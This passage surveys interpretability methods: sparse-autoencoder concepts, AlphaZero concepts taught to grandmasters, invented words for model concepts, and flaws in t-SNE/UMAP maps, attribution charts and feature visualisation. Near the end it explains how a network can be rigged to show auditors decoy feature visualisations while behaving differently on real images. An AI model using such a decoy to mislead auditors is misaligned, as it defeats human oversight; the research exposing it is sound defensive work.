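Building the concepts into the model can avoid this uncertainty. A *concept bottleneck* makes a network first rate an image on a list of concepts, then decide from the ratings alone. Experts usually write the list in advance, as MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) explains, but their list may not suit the task.

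The article reports on a method by De Santis, Tong, Brambilla and Kagal that takes the concepts from the network instead. According to a summary on daily.dev, a sparse autoencoder extracts concepts that a trained vision model has learned, and a language model that can process images describes them in words. The new model explains each prediction with at most five concepts. On bird species and skin lesions, it was more accurate than earlier bottleneck models but less accurate than models without a bottleneck.

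An explanation that cites the concept ratings is faithful by construction, because the prediction depends only on them. But a concept's label may still be wrong. If the network's "irregular border" rating also responds to hairs on the skin, the explanation will mislead a doctor even though its arithmetic is correct. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego, have combined concepts that people specify in advance with others that a sparse autoencoder discovers.

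### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them between runs. TopK autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues also use, varied more between runs than those trained with a certain sparsity penalty.

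This is worse than the instability of SHAP for users with many Likes, where a larger sample produced a stable answer. Here, a person could receive differently worded reasons for the same decision by the same model, and there is no larger sample to resolve the difference. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the directions are a useful way to divide up an embedding but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. The problem was still unresolved in October 2026. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", meaning that a dictionary can work well and still differ when it is trained again.

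Readable labels are also weaker evidence of what a network has learned than they seem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) concludes that label scores can't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. This can happen because even a random network produces different numbers for different words, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the word "Paris" appears. The label "mentions Paris" would accurately describe the text, but not anything the network had learned.

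Critics also doubt that a sparse autoencoder is worth the trouble when people already know which concept they are looking for. With labelled examples of the concept, they can fit a direction straight to the embedding. The autoencoder is trained without the labels, and its output contains no information that the embedding lacks. Fitting a direction can take very little data. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions in the chess program AlphaZero that represent the presence of particular pieces. Often about ten examples gave nearly the same accuracy as the full dataset, which gave up to 99%.

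### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the critics had tested the tool on the wrong task. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, such as detecting a given topic or making a model write about it. But researchers can't collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of candidate concepts, and researchers keep those that predict something.

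The reply comes from the five researchers who built the headline method, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, the distinction explains the evidence fairly well. If a second run had produced different directions, Movva and colleagues might have found 15 other patterns in the headlines, and the original 15 would still be true. The check on new headlines used only the words of each label, so a meaningless direction would probably have failed it.

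The defence doesn't extend to explaining a single decision. A rejected applicant needs the reasons the model used, not one of several lists of interesting patterns, and there are no new headlines on which to test those patterns. To find out what the model used, the developer would have to change the strength of a direction inside the network and see whether the decision changed.

Most of the newer work is on discovery. *Position* cites a study that used directions to analyze how people rate chatbot answers. Companies use these ratings in training, and the study found that raters often preferred toxic answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats directions as tags on texts and compares how often they appear in different models' answers. It found that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models of the time to state its assumptions.

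The method can also return unwanted explanations. If longer headlines get more clicks, for example, it may produce ten labels that all mean "is long". *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers name such variables in advance and accounts for them when selecting directions, much as the radiomics researchers needed to do with tumour volume. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to explaining decisions. It searches for directions that distinguish AI-written text and reports that the resulting cues make strong classifiers. A writer whose text is flagged could at least look for the named cue in it.

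### Extracting what AlphaZero knows

Some directions may have no good label. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters through examples alone.

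AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, of different strength, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network that told them apart:

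$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's representation after move $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the one for a rejected line. Keeping $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, small leaves most entries at zero. A vector of all zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so the software needs an extra rule to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

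The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more (or less) of some concept. Schut and colleagues tested the method on known concepts by strengthening the corresponding direction inside the network. For strategic themes such as "square vacancy", this could make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on the theme. The study of sex differences in retinal photographs lacked this kind of evidence, though the AlphaZero test covers only concepts that already had names.

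Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. They report that choosing a student in this way ruled out 97.6% of the concepts.
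- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and checked which set of representations could better reproduce the concept's direction. If AlphaZero's games did not do better throughout, they dropped the concept. This removed another 27.1%.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter measures what happens in games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate in a timed game. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games also covered only about 5% more independent directions than the human games did (8,269 against 7,857).

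### What the grandmasters learned

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept, and a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

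In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, then retreats to e3 when Black attacks it with a pawn. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept, and two out of four afterwards.

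| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Teaching didn't help with one concept, which involved using extra space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards, where AlphaZero pushed a pawn instead of winning material back.

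Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The gain matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. If it measures the variation between the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.32, because eight concepts show gains and two show losses, all in whole puzzles. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be chance but is much weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies.

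A larger problem is that no grandmaster practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero had such a control, and that version learned more from the concept's positions than from random ones. Without one, the grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It makes it plausible that experts can learn from a network something that nobody has put into words, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

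The researchers did try to describe the concepts. They linked the one in the bishop puzzle to known ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but admitted that their descriptions might not fully capture it. Teaching by example avoids this problem, but the grandmasters could play better moves without being able to state the rule, so the only way to check whether they and AlphaZero had the same concept was to set more puzzles. This approach may suit a doctor who will work with a model for years. It doesn't suit someone who wants to contest a single refusal, who has no use for a training course and couldn't cite an intuition in a complaint.

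### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, which Been Kim, one of the researchers in the chess study, wrote with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos, proposes a compromise between these two answers, which is to give a machine's concept a new name. An existing word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. With an invented name, researchers would have had to ask where it differs from what people call sentiment.

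Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a long description in ordinary words isn't enough, because people can't easily think or talk with a concept that takes a paragraph to state. Chess players use short names like "fork" and "pin" for this reason. Systems that surpass people by doing things people haven't thought of seem unlikely to converge on human concepts as they improve, though others expect machines to do so.

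Their demonstration adds a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trains only that word's embedding. The training data are pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer to prompts that contain the word. Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of the three tests, Gemma learned a new word for a human concept. When the first word replaced "ensure", the model met requests for a minimum length far more often. The second word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance of hitting a randomly chosen number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, while random guessing would reach 69% after ten. Using the second word made the guesses much more varied and substantially raised the chance of success.

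Only the third test conveyed a concept from the machine to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones so that it stood for what Gemma rates as good. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe that might be unsafe.

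The refusal suggests that Gemma rates its own refusals poorly, and the researchers confirmed that refusals often got the lowest scores. But they had to read the answers and describe the pattern in ordinary English to learn this. The new word let them ask the model for more examples of the concept it named, which a list of coordinates doesn't allow. None of the three tests checked whether a person who had used the word for a while could predict which answers Gemma would prefer.

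## Maps, charts and synthetic images: what visualisation can and cannot show

When researchers can't say what the coordinates of a learned representation mean, they often draw a picture instead. They may place every case as a dot on a map, chart the features that contributed most to a prediction, or generate an image that makes part of a network respond strongly. Researchers have tested whether people can trust what they see in all three kinds of picture.

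### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Suppose a network represents each of 10,000 photographs as 500 numbers, so each photograph is a point in a 500-dimensional space. *Dimensionality reduction* replaces the 500 numbers with a few new ones, often two, that software can plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) calculates each new number as a weighted sum of the original 500. Two newer methods, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018), position each point directly and are designed to keep neighbours close together.

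Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE:

1. For each point $i$, the software converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

2. It chooses $\sigma_i$, the reach of the neighbourhood, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the *perplexity*.
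3. It combines the two shares for each pair into a single value $p_{ij}$.
4. It places the points on a plane and calculates similar values $q_{ij}$ from the distances there, using a formula that falls more slowly with distance.
5. It moves the points to make $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible.

A pair of close neighbours that ends up far apart on the plane adds a lot to this sum, while the distances between points that were never neighbours matter much less. UMAP uses different mathematics for a similar purpose. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and then looks for a flat arrangement with similar links.

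The axes of such a map, like the coordinates of a learned representation, have no fixed meaning, because rotating the map doesn't change the distances between photographs. The map also doesn't show which of the 500 numbers put two photographs next to each other.

### What a plane has no room for

Three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four can't. In three dimensions four points can, and in 100 dimensions 101 can. The flat arrangement of four points that comes closest to equal spacing is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With 101 points on a plane, the largest distance must be more than nine times the smallest, no matter which software draws the map.

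Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found this problem in real data. Researchers in single-cell genomics measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, then map the cells. In data on mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were equally far apart. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

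A plane often can't preserve even which points are neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) treats a dataset as a list of which points are neighbours. It cites a 1989 result about drawings in which two points are neighbours exactly when they are closer than some fixed distance. For nearly all possible lists, such a drawing of $n$ points needs at least $n/15$ dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points.

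A random list is a poor model of real data, because in it a typical point is a neighbour of half of all the others. If each point has only a few neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The theorems are a good reason to expect mistakes on a map, but they don't show how many a particular map contains.

### Cells in the shape of an elephant

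Chari and Pachter counted the mistakes by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping. Their results imply that t-SNE and UMAP maps kept, on average, fewer than 14 of the 30. Such mistakes can change a decision. When Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different methods, both methods mixed the sets about equally well in the full data. On the UMAP maps, one method appeared to mix them thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

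Chari and Pachter trained a network to fit cells into any outline while preserving distances as well as it could, and used it to draw cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored the maps on how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type matched the full data. On three datasets, the elephant maps scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too.

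Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. Biologists mostly use the maps to see groups of cells, and in the elephant the cell types overlap heavily. Lause and colleagues therefore looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map:

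| | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours correctly indicate the cell's type | over 90% | under 62% |
| Neighbours are the same cells as in the full data | 15–40% | under 5% |

On a t-SNE or UMAP map, a cell's neighbour is therefore usually the wrong cell but the right type of cell.

The cell types came from software that had grouped the same data. Chari and Pachter point out that common programs use the same list of neighbours to group the cells and to draw the map, so a map that agrees with the groups isn't independent evidence for them. Lause and colleagues checked their result on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types while the elephant-shaped map and PCA did not. This convincingly answers the claim that the maps are arbitrary, but it doesn't help a biologist decide whether an unfamiliar cluster in real data is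 a new type of cell.

Both sides agree that maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations, but they disagree about using maps to explore data. Chari and Pachter call maps counterproductive even for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, as long as researchers check each hypothesis in the full data by other means. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) takes the same position as Lause and colleagues and compares maps to telescopes and microscopes. Its 21 authors include Kobak and one of the creators of UMAP.

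### How people use the maps

The case for maps depends on people treating them as suggestions, and many don't. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on software for visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Researchers often used the maps for tasks the methods don't support, such as judging how similar two clusters are from the gap between them. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

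Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps, some of whom considered t-SNE and UMAP "immune to criticism". Misuse continued after two influential guides, published in 2016 and 2019, warned against it. Some papers cited the original UMAP article as evidence that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of the data. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* claims more cautiously that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global dataset structure" than t-SNE. Even if that is right, it doesn't make the gaps between clusters on a UMAP map reliable.

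Choosing an older method such as PCA wouldn't solve the problem either. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, but still frequently use the resulting plots to confirm claims as well as to find ideas.

A misleading map can have consequences outside the laboratory. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes criticism of a project that aims to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States. The project published a UMAP map of genomes, coloured by participants' self-reported race. UMAP had created the sharp boundaries between the map's apparent clusters, and readers had no way to see this.

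### The same map from different data

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't show how strongly clusters are separated. t-SNE draws the map using each neighbour's share of a point's total similarity, which it calculates from squared distances. Suppose a point has two neighbours at distances of 1 and 1.73, so the squared distances are 1 and 3. If $2\sigma^2$ is 1, the neighbours' shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances almost equal, at 10.05 and 10.15, but the shares don't change because every term in the formula is multiplied by the same number, which cancels out.

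t-SNE therefore draws the same map for clearly separated clusters as for clusters that barely differ. Bergam and colleagues constructed such a double of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The nearest neighbour of each cell was the same as before, and so was the second nearest, and so on, but the clusters had almost merged. The maps were practically indistinguishable.

Nearly identical data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. They could make t-SNE draw very different maps by choosing those changes carefully.

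Adding a single point to a dataset can make its clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters until they added one point in the middle of the data. This happens because points in a high-dimensional cluster are usually farther from each other than from the cluster's centre. If the points have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, two of them are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. A point near the centre can therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE pulls them all towards it. UMAP was less sensitive to a single such point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

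Maps can also hide the unusual cases that an analyst is looking for. Bergam and colleagues show that on a t-SNE map of many points, the gap between one point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width. They mapped 5,050 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, from the public card data with the unnamed components V1 to V28. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the legitimate payments, whereas PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

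Jeon and colleagues, however, list finding outliers among the tasks suited to t-SNE and UMAP, citing a study in which people did this best with those two methods. The two groups probably mean different things by an outlier. For Jeon and colleagues, it can be a point that doesn't clearly belong to any cluster, for example because it was mislabelled, while for Bergam and colleagues it is a point far from all the others. A fraud team looking for distant points would do better to measure distances in the full data, or at least to look at a PCA plot as well.

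### Marking the unreliable dots

Some researchers try to show which parts of a map to distrust. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, keep a finished map fixed, add one new point and calculate where it would land. They then move the point gradually through the original space, for example from the middle of one cluster to that of another. Its dot would move smoothly across a PCA plot, but on a t-SNE map it may suddenly jump.

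Liu and colleagues describe two ways such jumps distort a map. The software may pull overlapping clusters apart, so the data look less ambiguous than they are, or it may break a smooth cloud into small, meaningless clumps. The second problem is worse when the perplexity is low. Their method scores every dot for each kind of jump without needing to know the true groups.

They tried the first score on an image-recognition network's learned representation of photographs. t-SNE placed many of the photographs that the network was unsure how to classify inside well-separated clusters, so an ambiguous photograph might appear among the cats as if it clearly showed a cat. High scores tended to pick out these photographs. This is useful for explaining a model's decisions, because ambiguous cases are often the ones that need checking.

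The method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. On four datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, removing a point changed the map by 3% to 7% on average, which supports the assumption. The point that Bergam and colleagues added to the middle of their data is a clear exception, so the scores may fail on data with a similar point.

Analysts can also draw the map several times. t-SNE and UMAP usually involve some randomness, and *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* argues that analysts should see how much the result varies. A cluster that appears in only some of the maps deserves little trust. But on some datasets the maps hardly change between runs even though the software is fitting noise, so a cluster that appears every time may not be real either. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a tool that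 displays the distortion in a map. All these aids help a reader judge whether two dots belong together, but the reader still has no name for what the two cases have in common.

### Charts that people read too much into

A chart of attributions seems safer than a map because each bar stands for one feature. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use such charts, observing 11 at work and surveying another 197. The participants used either SHAP or an additive model with a curve for each feature, the type of model Amsterdam later chose for its welfare system.

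The researchers had planted errors in the income data. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as software does when it fills in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38, which appeared as a spike on the chart. Some of the data scientists accepted the spike as a real effect of age. Overall, they trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The chart displayed the error, but readers had to know that 38 was the average age to recognise it.

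Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They showed participants explanations of a model that used up to seven health measurements to predict the risk of a disease. One explanation was a *decision-surface plot*, which shows how the prediction for one person changes as two of the measurements vary. The other five stay fixed at that person's values, which participants could read in the text beside the plot.

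For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could check using it and one that they could not. One statement they could not check was that the two measurements in the plot, body mass index and glucose, were the most influential of the seven. The right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation", because the researchers had picked the two at random from those the model used. The table gives the share of correct answers. In the last column, only the 39% is published, and the other figures are estimates from the regression that Xuan and colleagues report.

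| Explanation | Statement that readers could check | Statement that they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Participants understood the plot best, but they did worse than guessing when they had to notice what was missing from it. Many evidently assumed that the measurements in the plot were there because they were important. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who gave the wrong answer to statements about what was missing were also more confident than those who gave the right one.

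It is reasonable to assume that the features shown in a plot are important to the model's decision. One of the two models in the study, a decision tree, used only three of the seven measurements, so the plot always showed two of those three. A designer who wants to explain a decision will also usually choose important features. But readers can't tell from the plot how the designer chose them, so the designer should explain the choice in the text beside it.

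### Axes without names and patterns without a chart

A chart turns numbers into lengths, positions and colours. If the longest bar belongs to x12, a reader can see that x12 mattered most, as they could from a table. But x12 has no familiar name like "age" or "body mass index", and a chart can't show what it means because that information isn't in the plotted numbers. The meaning has to come from documentation, the raw data or an experiment, such as the shuffling of scans that showed the radiomics features reflected tumour size.

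The shape of a curve can give a clue to what x12 means. If the predicted risk jumps whenever x12 is exactly 0, the zeros may stand for missing values. If the risk rises and falls every 24 units, x12 may be a time in hours. Someone who knows how the company collects its data can check these guesses, but a customer usually can't.

Charts that show one or two features at a time can miss a pattern that depends on three, even when every axis has a name. Suppose a model flags people who have exactly one or all three of the characteristics A, B and C, and all eight combinations are equally common. The model flags half of the people with A and half of those without it. The same is true of B and C, so a chart of any single characteristic would be flat. Charts of two characteristics would also be flat. Among people with both A and B, for example, the model flags only those who also have C, which is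 half of them, and the share is the same for every other combination of two. The six charts would suggest that the model ignores all three characteristics, although together they fully determine its decision.

A decision-surface plot for one person avoids this averaging by keeping C fixed. For somebody without C, the plot shows that the model flags people who have either A or B but not both, while for somebody with C, it flags people who have both or neither. Both plots are correct, but a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other person. Models like Rotterdam's, in which variables interact in larger groups, would need many more plots.

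### Drawing what a unit responds to

For networks that process images, researchers can produce pictures of a different kind. *Feature visualisation* creates an artificial image that makes one unit of the network, such as a single neuron, respond as strongly as possible. The software starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the response. It repeats this many times:

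$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\bigl[a(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's response and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $R$ penalises images that look like static, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the unit's response is $2x_1-x_2$. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, the first step moves the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the response from 0.5 to 1. The process ends with a white pixel next to a black one, where the response is 2. That image describes this unit well. In a deep network, the result may be a collage of fur, eyes and curves, and the viewer has to guess which part matters.

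In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can use synthetic images to predict a unit's response. Participants saw examples that made a unit respond strongly and others that made it respond weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would produce the stronger response. The examples were either synthetic images or ordinary photographs from a large collection.

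| Examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 82% correct | 92% correct |
| One | 65% correct | 73% correct |

The synthetic images helped people do better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. But the photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, helped more. People were also faster and more confident with the photographs, and the advantage held for both experts and laypeople.

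The task favours photographs to some extent, because the new images were photographs too. That seems fair if the aim is to predict what a network will do with the images it normally receives. The test used photographs that produced very strong or very weak responses, so it doesn't show how well either kind of example would help with the ordinary cases in between. Choosing the right photograph also doesn't require naming the concept.

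Synthetic images have a more basic weakness, which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes*. The software searches among images that no camera would produce, and a network may treat these differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built networks that take advantage of this. In simplified form, the response of a manipulated unit is

$$a(x)=\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\,a_{\text{real}}(x)+s(x)\,a_{\text{decoy}}(x)$$

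where $s(x)$ is 1 if the network detects a synthetic image and 0 if it detects a photograph. Suppose that $a_{\text{real}}$ responds to faces and $a_{\text{decoy}}$ to flowers. With photographs, the unit detects faces as before. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so $s$ is 1, and the software produces a picture of flowers. An auditor who relied on that picture would be completely wrong about what the unit does in practice.

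Synthetic images can be a concern even when no company has tampered with its network. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks processed these images very differently from photographs. They also proved that feature visualisation can be relied on only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on attributions, the proof is about guarantees, so a particular synthetic image may still be a good guide. To find out, a researcher has to check it against the unit's response to real photographs.

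### Where a picture helps

Pictures are most useful when they show something that people already know how to read. Suppose a patient's heart rate averaged 80 over an hour. A plot of the original signal shows whether it stayed near 80 or kept switching between 50 and 110, which can't be seen from the average. A doctor can judge that plot without knowing anything about the model. The displays that link features to raw data place the signal beside the computed feature, so the doctor can also notice if a sensor came loose for ten minutes.

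The earliest plot of two principal components that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows shell measurements from 48 turtles, with the females larger than the males. Its axes are weighted sums of these measurements, but a reader can connect them to the size and shape of a shell because the original measurements had names.

Maps of unnamed coordinates can still help catch mistakes in data. According to de Bodt and colleagues, researchers have used them to find duplicated samples, wrong labels and differences caused by processing samples in separate batches. In a collection of scientific abstracts, a map revealed clusters of retracted papers. These uses avoid most of the problems with maps because the researcher can check the suspicious records directly. For example, a researcher can confirm that a cluster is the same photograph saved 20 times even if the map distorts its distance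 from other points.

Plainer charts often work better than a map for comparing cases. Chari and Pachter recommend heat maps, with a row for each gene and a column for each cell or group, to show which genes set a group apart. They also suggest tree diagrams to show how similar groups are. A lender or a hospital could do the same with a few named features, placing a case next to similar ones that had a different outcome. If the cases are images with no named features, it could show the images themselves, chosen by their distance in the full representation rather than on a map. The viewer still has to work out what the images share, and can test a guess by predicting the model's response to new ones.
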